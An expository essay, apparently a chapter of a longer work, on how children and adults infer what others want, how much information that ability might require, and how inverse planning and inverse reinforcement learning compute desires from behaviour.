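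If children change how they understand desires because of evidence, then giving them the right evidence should speed up the change. Doan and Denison (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, showed infants younger than 18 months two adults who liked either the same objects or different ones, and then gave the infants a version of the broccoli test. Infants who had seen the adults disagree tended to give the experimenter the food she liked, while the others tended to give her the food they liked themselves. A few minutes of evidence moved children past a limit that otherwise takes months to disappear, which would be surprising if the change came purely from the brain maturing.

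### Helpers and hinderers

The boldest claims about innateness came from a different experiment, in which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the infants were then offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* recounts that Hamlin and her co-authors concluded from this 2007 study that the ability to judge individuals by how they treat others is innate. Choosing the helper seems to require a baby to work out what the climber wanted and then prefer the character that helped it.

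*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. In the original videos the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, and infants may have just liked the character they associated with the bouncing. Other laboratories also had trouble replicating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran a version with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

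The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the helper condition, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object with no goal, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

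After the failed replication, the hill experiment no longer counts as evidence that babies are born preferring helpers. The original study tested 28 infants, and a study twenty times as large should have found the effect if anything like it existed. The failure is much weaker evidence against the claim that infants understand goals, because a baby could understand that the climber wants to reach the top without caring who helps.

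Hamlin's laboratory has not given up on the wider claim. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants over Zoom, showing them a puppet that dropped its ball. Infants looked more at a puppet that always returned the ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet acted out of character just one time in five, the preference became unreliable or vanished. Woo and colleagues add that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, still find a preference for helpers.

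They may be right about the preference, but looking is a weaker sign of liking than reaching, and an eleven-month-old has spent most of a year among people who hand things back to her. A skill that fails after one inconsistent act would also be of limited use with real people, who don't always act consistently.

### Learning to read minds

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, in *The Cultural Evolution of Mind Reading* (2014), compare reading minds to reading print. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes for literacy, yet literate adults read effortlessly and have brain regions that specialise in it. Heyes and Frith allow that infants may have a simple inborn means of anticipating behaviour, but they argue that children learn explicit mind-reading, which involves thinking about another person's mental states as such, largely from adults who talk to them about thoughts and feelings.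 They point to Samoa, where people consider it improper to discuss what others are thinking and children pass standard tests of mind-reading much later than in Europe.

The usual test is about beliefs. In the version that *Language as a Window to the Mind* describes, a boy puts his toy plane in one place and leaves, and a girl moves it while he is gone. The child being tested has to say where the boy will look for it when he comes back. To pass, the child must answer based on where the boy thinks the plane is rather than where it really is. Most children in Europe and North America first pass tests like this at around four.

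Nicaragua provided a natural experiment on whether language helps people understand others' false beliefs. Before the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and no common sign language. When new schools brought them together, the first pupils created a basic one, and younger children who joined later made it much richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, gave signers from both groups a false-belief task that used pictures and needed very little language. The older signers, by then in their twenties, had few signs for mental states, and most failed. The younger signers, about 17 on average, did much better. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and their scores had risen.

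The groups were small, but the result is striking because the people who failed were adults with jobs and friends. An immature brain can't explain their failure. The result also suggests that people can manage daily life with others without doing well on this test, so failing it does not mean they are unable to understand others.

### The nativist reply

Nativists, who hold that the core of theory of mind is inborn, answer that standard tests measure too much besides mind-reading. A child has to follow a story, understand an odd question and hold back the obvious answer. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) explain that tasks that only track where a child looks demand far less, so toddlers might show abilities in them that spoken tests hide. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*, review two decades of such work as evidence that children reason about mental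 states from early on.

This doesn't explain why conversation and siblings affect when children pass. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, concedes the point and offers a revised nativism, in which young children already have the concept of belief but don't realise that the experimenter is asking about it, because people seldom talk about beliefs with them. Conversation teaches them when beliefs are relevant. This is a reasonable explanation of why a three-year-old misunderstands a question, but it is less convincing when applied to Nicaraguan adults completing a set of pictures.

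The reply also depends on toddlers really passing the easier tests, and some attempts to replicate those findings have failed. An influential experiment found that 25-month-olds look in advance towards the place where a mistaken person will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this result, first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 children of the original age. *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task* reports similar failures with two-year-olds who had to hand an adult the right object.

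A large collaboration then ran an easier test of whether people's eye movements distinguish someone who knows where something is from someone who doesn't. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), 703 adults clearly made the distinction, but 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. Toddlers did anticipate actions from simple goals in pilot studies, so the method could detect anticipation at that age. Some positive results still appear. PsyPost's *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds* describes an experiment in which infants adjusted how they communicated to correct a partner's mistaken belief.

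The case for an inborn understanding of beliefs is therefore weak at present. The evidence that children understand desires early is stronger, and desire inference depends mostly on that understanding. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from basic desires to false beliefs. Repacholi and Gopnik's 18-month-olds passed the broccoli test although about four in five did not yet say "want" or any similar word, so children can't be learning all of this from talking about minds. Some researchers question how much the test proves. Schuenemann (2022) describes a debate between those who think children grasp that desires are subjective before they grasp the same about beliefs, and those who think they come to understand both together. If the second group is right, the toddlers may have linked the woman to broccoli without grasping that the same food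 could be good for her and bad for them.

"Innate" best describes something small, an early readiness to treat hands and moving agents as having goals, perhaps along with a tendency to watch people closely. Even three-month-olds' understanding of reaching seems to improve with practice. Knowing that other people have different tastes comes later and responds to evidence, and explicit reasoning about beliefs depends heavily on language and contact with other people. A small innate bias could still matter enormously, because it would direct a general learner towards people instead of objects. These experiments don't rule that out, and a machine trained on human conversation gets a similar bias from whoever picks its data.

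### How often adults are right

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed the best-known measure of everyday mind-reading. In the basic version, a hidden camera films two people sitting in a waiting room. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, they watch it again, paused at the other person's stopping points, and guess the other person's thought or feeling at each one. Independent raters score how closely each guess matches what that person wrote down.

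In *Everyday Mind Reading* (2003), Ickes reports that strangers typically score about 20%, and that close friends and married couples rarely score more than about 35%. The test is demanding because a passing thought could be about almost anything. A wife who guesses that her husband felt bored gets little credit if he was worrying about the car. So although the scores show that people follow only a fraction of each other's thoughts, they don't show that people are wrong about each other's wants two times in three.

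When patients are too ill to speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would accept in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

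Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%, so 68% accuracy is not impressive for a spouse or a child deciding about life support. Some of that accuracy may not come from knowing the patient. If most patients refuse a ventilator in a hopeless case, a stranger who always predicts refusal will do quite well. However, the questions were hypothetical and patients sometimes change their own answers over time, so even a surrogate who knew the patient perfectly would score below 100%.

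When people misjudge what others want, they tend to err towards what they want themselves. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, found that surrogates' predictions were closer to the treatment they would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted. Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010), in *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, found something similar when they asked three- to five-year-olds to pick a present for their mothers, whose wishes differed from the children's. Children whose own desires had already been satisfied chose suitable presents significantly more often. An unmet desire evidently makes it harder to act on what someone else wants, much as simulation theory predicts when people fail to set their own wants aside.

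Knowing someone for longer doesn't reliably make people better at predicting what that person wants. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2011), in *Older but not wiser*, asked couples to predict each other's ratings of items such as films, food and kitchen designs. Couples together for about two years predicted more accurately than couples together for about forty, although the longer-term couples were more confident. Perhaps people stop checking once they feel sure, or their tastes change without either partner mentioning it. The couples who had been together longer were also older, so the length of the relationship may not be the cause.

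Projection helps when someone knows little about another person except that the two are alike in most respects, because her own preferences are then a better guide than a random guess. It fails where people differ, and researchers deliberately ask about those cases because they can't tell good judges from bad ones with a question that everybody answers the same way.

These figures understate how often people are right, because studies leave out predictions that almost anyone would get right. No study tests, for example, whether a man can predict that his wife would rather go without coffee than have a bystander injured to get it. People are extremely accurate about the huge number of wants that nearly everyone shares, but only moderately accurate about the wants that set one person apart, even when that person is a parent or spouse. To match human skill, a machine would need to be almost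 faultless on the shared wants but only moderately accurate on the distinctive ones.

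## How much information the human ability contains

People must hold some information about one another to judge so reliably what nearly everyone wants. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky calls a person's entire morality a "huge but finite" structure but gives no figure. If the ability to work out what people want takes a few megabytes of information, a machine might acquire it as a minor part of learning about the world. If it takes more information than all the text people have ever written contains, no machine could get it from that text. Biology helps narrow the range because the inborn part of the ability has to fit into what people inherit.

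### A ceiling from DNA

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, called bases, so each base can carry at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, rounds this up to a gigabyte and compares it with about an hour of streaming video. Everyone inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, but the two copies are so alike that listing their differences would add little to the total.

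The same 775 megabytes also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body, and many stretches of it are repetitive and would compress well. The inborn part of the ability to infer what people want must therefore be far smaller.

Comparing people with chimpanzees gives a tighter figure for whatever is uniquely human. A commonly cited count is about 35 million single-base differences between the two genomes. These can be listed compactly by recording the distance from each difference to the next. The gaps average about 89 bases and take about 8 bits each to record. Recording which of the three other letters appears at each difference takes another 1.6 bits. That makes about 9.5 bits per difference, or roughly 40 megabytes in all.

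This count is incomplete. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* that comparisons have traditionally left out the most repetitive and fastest-changing parts of ape genomes. About 8% of the human genome was missing from the older reference. Writing out that 8% in full, without using the chimpanzee sequence, would add about 62 megabytes, and inserted and deleted stretches elsewhere would add more.

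However, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, think that probably only a small fraction of the differences contribute significantly to human traits. If one single-base difference in ten affected behaviour, which is surely generous, the list would take less than 6 megabytes. Luo and colleagues also identified the 1,596 regions that have changed fastest since the split from chimpanzees. These cover about 1.7 million bases, which would fit in 425 kilobytes. But some of those regions changed quickly only because they mutate easily, so this figure isn't an estimate of what makes people human.

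The 40 megabytes is a conditional complexity, the amount of information needed to describe a human genome to someone who already has a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees live in groups and have to anticipate one another, so the shared part of the genome may contain much of what people use to read each other. A machine builder who starts without the chimpanzee genome has to supply that shared information too.

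### Outside the genome

DNA does nothing until a cell reads it. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the DNA is the program and the cell is part of the machine that runs it. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* describes genomic "encoding" as a metaphor because even a single gene yields its usual protein only under the right conditions outside the genome. A fertilised egg also comes with membranes, proteins and usually a womb, which the 775 megabytes doesn't include. But similar machinery also builds lizards, so it seems unlikely to hold much information about what people want.

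Upbringing is a more serious omission. Suppose a child hears 100 million words by the age of twelve and each carries about 10 bits. That is 125 megabytes from speech, a sixth of the genome's capacity, and the child has also been watching people. Nicaraguan signers who grew up with few signs for mental states did badly on false-belief tests as adults, so some of this experience evidently matters. People also learn facts that aren't in their DNA, such as the usual price of a coffee. The upper limit on the information in an adult's ability is therefore roughly the genome, the conditions it needs, and whatever the person has retained from a lifetime of experience.

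Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* traces human values to evolution, which works through genes. A forum commenter argued that if this account is true, values must be far less complicated than the genome. The commenter estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was about 1,000 times bigger than the genome, so anyone who accepts the account should not be surprised that GPT-4 can represent human values well. They should be surprised only if a model much smaller than the genome could do so accurately. The commenter rejected Yudkowsky's account on other grounds.

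OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, but the argument would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high or too low. Its weak step is inferring what an adult's values are from where values come from. A liking for sweetness may be inherited, but a view on switching off life support also draws on hospitals, laws and arguments that no gene describes. The genome limits what people start with, but adult values could be more complex. Still, the commenter's test is good because it is definite. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 750 megabytes, just under the size of the genome.

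### How a small genome builds a large brain

A brain's wiring contains far more information than the genome can hold. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections in total. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need 3,700 trillion bits, around 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

A worm's genome can specify every connection among its 302 neurons, but the human genome is too small to do the same for a human brain. Zador argues that it instead holds rules for wiring, much as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. He calls this compression of the brain's wiring into the genome the "genomic bottleneck".

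Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill can pass through such a squeeze. They used a network with 636,010 parameters that learns to recognise handwritten digits, and a far smaller "genomic" network that generates its connections. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeated a cycle 500 times:

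1. Train the large network briefly on the digits.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting connections.
3. Use the small network to generate a new large network, and start again from that.

A small network with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, produced a large network that classified 94% of digits correctly before any further training. Ordinary training reached 98%. When the small network had 613 parameters, the large one classified 79% correctly. In a video game, performance stayed almost perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

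So the number of connections in a brain is a poor guide to how much information evolution had to supply. These results also weaken the argument, made by some people, that the genome is too small for specialised inborn skills, since a specific skill took up very little room. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own species. An inborn talent for inferring what people want could fit in the genome many times over, and only evidence from children can settle whether humans have one.

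The experiments also suggest that compact inborn knowledge can be narrow. A network that started from the compressed digit-reader learned to recognise pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one that did not. But rules compressed from colour photographs of animals and vehicles did help a network learn to read house numbers. Recognising digits is very different from understanding a friend, and no one has compressed a social skill in this way.

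### Cheap for a person, expensive for a machine

How much additional information a skill requires depends on what its owner already has. If people understand each other partly by simulation, as some evidence from children and adults suggests, someone predicting a friend's choice can use their own brain, which already gets tired, likes warm drinks and dislikes walking in the rain. The only additional information they need is how to run it on the friend's situation without acting on the result, plus a few corrections for how the friend differs, such as a fondness for tea.

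As an invented example, suppose a full description of the parts of a brain that produce wants and choices takes 500 megabytes, and the instructions for using them as a model of someone else take 10 kilobytes. Building the predictor would then take 10 kilobytes of information starting from a human brain, but just over 500 megabytes, or 50,000 times as much, starting from nothing. Evolution, starting from a brain that already made decisions, could have added the instructions in about 8,400 single-base changes, at 9.5 bits each, which is a tiny share of the 35 million that separate people from chimpanzees. An engineer starting from a chess program would need the full 500 megabytes as well as the instructions.

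This is the strongest argument that inferring what people want is a separate problem, and it explains why people tend to underestimate the information involved. Guessing that a friend wants her coffee hot feels effortless because most of the information it requires is already in our brains. So the small genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees doesn't show that the ability would be easy to add to a machine, since a computer may need far more new information than an ape did.

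A machine can also need less extra information if it has already learned about people from data, even if it can't simulate them with a brain like theirs. A machine trained on millions of conversations doesn't get tired, but it has a great deal of evidence about what tired people do. If it has built a good model of people from that evidence, it may already have most of the 500 megabytes.

### The pointer

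A simple rule of Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. Let V be a full description of what people want and M a model of the world. Then

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M) + a small overhead

This is true because running the shortest program that outputs M, and then the shortest program that turns M into V, outputs V. The shortest program for V therefore can't be much longer than the two together. The extra length covers the instruction to join them and a marker for where the first program ends. Even for a program of a billion bits, the marker needs only about 60 bits.

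A good world model has to include people, since they build cities, set prices and start wars. K(M) may then be billions of bits while K(V|M), the extra information needed to get from the model to what people want, is tiny. If the model can answer questions in English, "How much would she like this outcome?" takes about 300 bits at 8 bits per character. If a single number inside the model tracks how much she would like it, 40 bits are enough to pick that number out of a trillion. The description of V given M is a pointer into M, like the starting position that replaced 10,000 random digits once the book containing them was available.

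Yudkowsky's "huge but finite" is a claim about K(V), so it is compatible with a very short pointer. People who argue about whether values are "simple" often have different quantities in mind. But the inequality does not guarantee a short pointer. A model could predict crowds and markets well yet contain nothing that corresponds to one person's idea of a good life, and K(V|M) would then be large. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on K(V), because most of M concerns rivers, engines and tax law, which may have nothing to do with anyone's wants.

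A short pointer can also be wrong. The friend who asks for coffee at ten at night, after a week of bad sleep, may also choose coffee every night it is on offer. If she thought it over, she might prefer to sleep. A good model of her would predict her words, her choices and her considered opinion, and each prediction would have its own pointer. Choosing among the three takes only about 1.6 bits, but an optimiser given the wrong pointer could keep giving her coffee when, on reflection, she would rather sleep.

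The shortest pointer may well be one of the wrong ones. What she will say is an event in the world, so the model already has to predict it. Specifying what she would want on reflection takes further details, such as how long she reflects, what she learns in the meantime and who is allowed to persuade her. A search biased toward short descriptions would therefore tend to select what she will say rather than what she would want on reflection.

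Evidence can correct this, and in principle very little is needed. Forty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out a 40-bit pointer, because each can halve the number of candidates. But an answer helps only when the candidates give different results and someone knows which result is right. When she asks for coffee at breakfast and is glad of it afterwards, all three pointers give the same result, so observing a million such breakfasts would not help to distinguish them.

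### How genes could refer to a learned concept

Evolution also faced a pointer problem, because genes that make people care about their families must somehow connect that care to the idea of a family, which a child forms only after birth.

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that the genome can't directly specify circuits that detect most learned ideas, such as thoughts of death, family or a cheating partner, because the cortex probably learns most of its contents from scratch. He compares this to building an AI that values trees. Before training, nobody knows which part of the network will represent trees, so nobody can write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The genome can specify circuits attached to the senses, because the wiring there is predictable. For example, it could specify a detector for cute faces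 connected to the eye.

Perhaps the genome could rely on concepts forming in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that brain areas develop very differently in people born blind, who still care about others. He once gave about an 8% chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3%.

One critic suggested that genes could pick out a concept by example. Genes might encode rough templates of a few trees and, once the brain has matured, form connections to whichever neurons respond most strongly. Another reader proposed a circuit that stores the face a baby sees most often. Turner granted that such schemes are possible but doubted that the more abstract ones would work in practice.

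A later review of the post went further and called its central claim confused. It argued that evolution built circuits for fear, hunger and pain long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. By adulthood, on this account, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear response. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

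The reviewer's mechanism is plausible, and it makes "inaccessible" too strong a word, but it still supports Turner on the amount of information. If learning attaches an innate fear to a new idea, the genes have to supply only the fear and the ability to learn, and the idea can come from experience. This fits the evidence from infants, who seem to be born with little understanding of other people.

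### How simple the innate drives are

If the genome supplies mainly drives and a way of learning, it matters how much information the drives contain. In an essay arguing that AI is easy to control, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose say that innate human drives are relatively simple. They add that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through rewards and examples, yet still produce adults who are mostly "reasonably pro-social". They argue that developers should do better because they can inspect and adjust every part of an AI.

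Steven Byrnes, who researches how such drives work in the brain, agrees that they are simple compared with a large trained model. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) guesses that the part related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a program outline in near-English). But he says nobody knows what those lines are, and asks why a simple solution should comfort anyone who doesn't have it. He also credits evolution, rather than parents, with most of the success in raising decent adults.

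Five hundred lines of 40 characters would come to about 20 kilobytes, a tiny part of the genome. There are 2^160,000 possible texts of that length, so no one could find the right one by guessing, but engineers wouldn't search blindly. One reader replied to Byrnes that simple drives should be easier to reproduce by experiment, because there is less to get right and developers can look inside an AI as they go. That is a fair point, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still describes what code would lead to good social motives as an unsolved problem.

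The estimate in lines also depends on what the lines may refer to. "Feel bad when a friend is hurt" is one line only for a system that can already recognise friends and injuries. The estimate is therefore another conditional complexity. The line also includes a pointer into a learned model, and Turner and his critics disagree about where such pointers come from.

Byrnes also distinguishes adult preferences, which human ratings of an AI's answers reflect, from innate drives, and this distinction matters more for desire inference. He describes the drive behind laughter as an odd mixture of hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and nothing like an adult's sense of humour. A comment on *The heritability of human values* gives rough sizes of perhaps thousands of lines for the inborn reward circuitry and millions or billions for everything an adult likes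 and wants. A machine that has to fetch the right coffee needs to know the adult's preferences or have a way of working them out. Knowing the innate drives would help only if the machine could also reproduce the childhood that turns them into adult preferences.

Some neuroscientists doubt that the drives are simple. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review maps of the whole mouse brain that sort neurons by which genes they use. The cortex is large but consists of many copies of similar cells. The greatest variety of cell types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control breathing, hunger and fear. Chen and Macosko interpret these regions as a "steering subsystem" that acts as the animal's reward function, with many special cases that had to evolve one at a time. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise describes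 them as a built-in teacher whose signals are much more varied than the reward functions used to train AI.

The cell counts are good evidence that this part of the brain is intricate, but they don't measure how much of it concerns other people. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to work in sequence without letting food into the airway, and a machine doesn't need that ability to predict that someone wants lunch. Chen and Macosko do include compassion and social bonding among the inborn drives, but Byrnes's hundreds of lines for compassion could easily be part of a much longer program for everything else. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of two subsystems, so their interpretation doesn't independently support his. To determine how large the social part is, researchers would have to identify which of these cell types respond to other people and work out what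 those cells compute.

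## Calculating a person's desires from what they do

Nobody yet knows what those brain cells compute, but psychologists and computer scientists have written programs that do part of the same job. These programs take a record of a person's actions and calculate what she probably wants. Most use inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals by working out which goals would make its actions likely. Writing such a program also shows which parts a general optimiser already has and which parts somebody must add.

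### Running a planner in reverse

Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that someone has a particular goal, given what she has done. P(goal), called the prior, is how likely that goal seemed before anyone watched her. P(actions | goal) is how likely she would be to act this way if she had the goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right side for every goal on its list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

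To get P(actions | goal), the program runs a planner, which works out how valuable each available action would be to someone with that goal. People don't always take the best action, so researchers usually add some noise:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost never makes a mistake.

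Suppose a woman stands halfway between two cafés, one to her east and one to her west, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. A step towards the café she wants is worth 1 more to her than a step away from it, and β is 2. She steps east.

1. If she wants the eastern café, the probability of that step is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.
2. If she wants the western café, it is about 0.12.
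3. The priors are equal, so the probability that she wants the eastern café is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.
4. After another step east, the calculation uses 0.88² and 0.12², and the probability rises to 0.98.

If the observer knew that she goes to the western café nine days out of ten, the same two steps would give probabilities of only 0.45 and then 0.86. If he started with equal priors but knew that she tends to wander (β = 0.5), the steps would give 0.62 and then 0.73.

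The planner in this calculation could be the same program that finds the woman a route to a café. A general optimiser already contains a planner, probably a very good one, and using it to infer goals from actions takes little extra code. The conditional complexity of the inference given the optimiser is therefore only a few bits, though the inference can take a lot of computing because the program has to plan for every goal on the list.

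However, the planner doesn't supply the list of goals, the prior or the error model, which is the rule for how people fall short of the best plan. In the example, someone typed in two cafés, equal odds and β = 2. If the woman is walking to a postbox, the program will still give the eastern café a probability of 0.98.

### How well the formula matches human judgement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this formula. Sixteen people watched a cartoon agent move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to one of the goals. If the agent walked around the wall instead, people concluded that it probably wanted a different goal, as the formula predicts.

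The best version of the model had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. But a crude rule, that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two usually give the same answer when an agent heads straight for something. Their predictions differed in a later experiment, in which 23 people saw an agent's past routes and judged which way it would go from a new starting point. The best inverse-planning model had a correlation of 0.96 with those judgments, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule.

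The best model differed between experiments. In the first, it allowed the agent to change its destination. In the route-prediction experiment, it allowed the agent to make a stop on the way. A model with one fixed destination performed very poorly in that experiment, with a correlation of −0.03. All these models assumed that the agent plans approximately well, so their results differed mainly because they allowed different kinds of goals.

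People also act on mistaken beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks around a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Onlookers judge that he wanted food from a Mexican truck and had expected to find one around the corner. To reproduce that judgement, the model has to account for what the student could see and what he believed, as well as what he wanted.

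Across 73 such scenarios, the model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlation for desires fell to 0.72 in a version that assumed the student was never mistaken, and to 0.75 in one that assumed walking took no effort. A rule based only on his movements reached 0.62 for desires, although it matched people's judgements of beliefs about as well as the full model did.

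The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the 73 scenarios fell into seven types, and the model mostly predicted differences between types. Within a type, it had almost no success in predicting how people's desire ratings varied. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have behaved as the student did, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour.

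In *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that people do a simple version of this reasoning from early childhood, assuming that others choose the option whose rewards most outweigh its drawbacks. In one test, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet chose each snack once, the children concluded that it preferred crackers.

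To see why this is sensible, suppose crackers are worth 5 to the puppet and cookies 4. It takes the crackers when both are equally far away. If the crackers are harder to reach and the extra effort takes 2 off their value, they are worth only 3, and it takes the cookies. The same subtraction can be used to infer how hard an action is for someone. Children saw two puppets take cookies from a low box when there were crackers on a high one. One puppet was known to prefer crackers, and the other liked both equally. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

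Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that this theory describes how people think others act, not how they really act. The correlations with human judgement likewise all measure agreement with onlookers rather than accuracy, because a cartoon agent has no actual wants. A program that reasoned exactly as a patient's relatives do would presumably still get the patient's treatment wishes wrong about a third of the time.

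### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

The noise formula treats every mistake as a slip by someone who knows the best plan. But people often make mistakes because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a game in which three gems lie in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. In one case, an agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem.

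A person watching can easily see that the agent wanted the blue gem. A perfect planner that wanted it would never have opened that door, so the program needs a model of limited planning:

1. It starts with many guesses, each of which includes a goal.
2. For each guess, it simulates an agent that searches for a plan only until a randomly chosen limit, follows the unfinished plan, and then plans again.
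3. After each real move, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit.
4. When too few guesses still carry much weight, it drops the poor ones and sometimes tries other goals again.

The program can also be much faster, because it extends a plan only when the person's actions go past its end. In a test with 20 possible goals, it took 28 seconds per move on average, while a standard method that tried to work out a complete policy for each goal took about 18 minutes.

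Eight people, a small sample, judged the agent's goal on ten paths, most of them inefficient or failed. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a version of the standard method, even though the researchers had given that version the full paths in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran the program on moves made by five human players and checked its answers against the players' real goals. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, its top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem game, which has three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks, which has five.

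This is better evidence than a correlation with onlookers' judgements, and it suggests that a stronger optimiser isn't automatically better at inferring what people want. An optimiser that never walks into a dead end needs a way to represent people who do. Search limits are an easy way to add this, because they reuse the planner and just stop it early. They don't help to list the possible goals, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their program chooses from a short list, while the goals people pursue are practically endless.

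### Recovering a whole reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid the short list by recovering the person's whole reward function from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and finding behaviour that scores well.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. They found that there are always many. One of them gives every outcome a score of zero, which makes all behaviour equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal.

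Suppose someone always chooses coffee over tea, and a reward function scores each drink from 0 to 1. Her choices fit a score of 0 for both drinks, but they also fit 1 for coffee and either 0 or 0.9 for tea. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, which here means 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. That rules out the all-zero answer, but the preference for a wide gap comes from the researchers, not her behaviour. If the coffee machine breaks, a robot using these scores gains nothing by bringing her tea, even if she likes it nearly as much.

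Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), showed that a machine can sometimes do a task well without identifying the expert's reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these could be minutes taken and sudden stops. If her trips average 20 minutes and 2 sudden stops, weights of −1 per minute and −5 per stop give an average score of −30, while weights of −3 and −1 give −62. A machine whose trips have the same averages will get the same score as she does under either set of weights, so it can match her without knowing which is correct.

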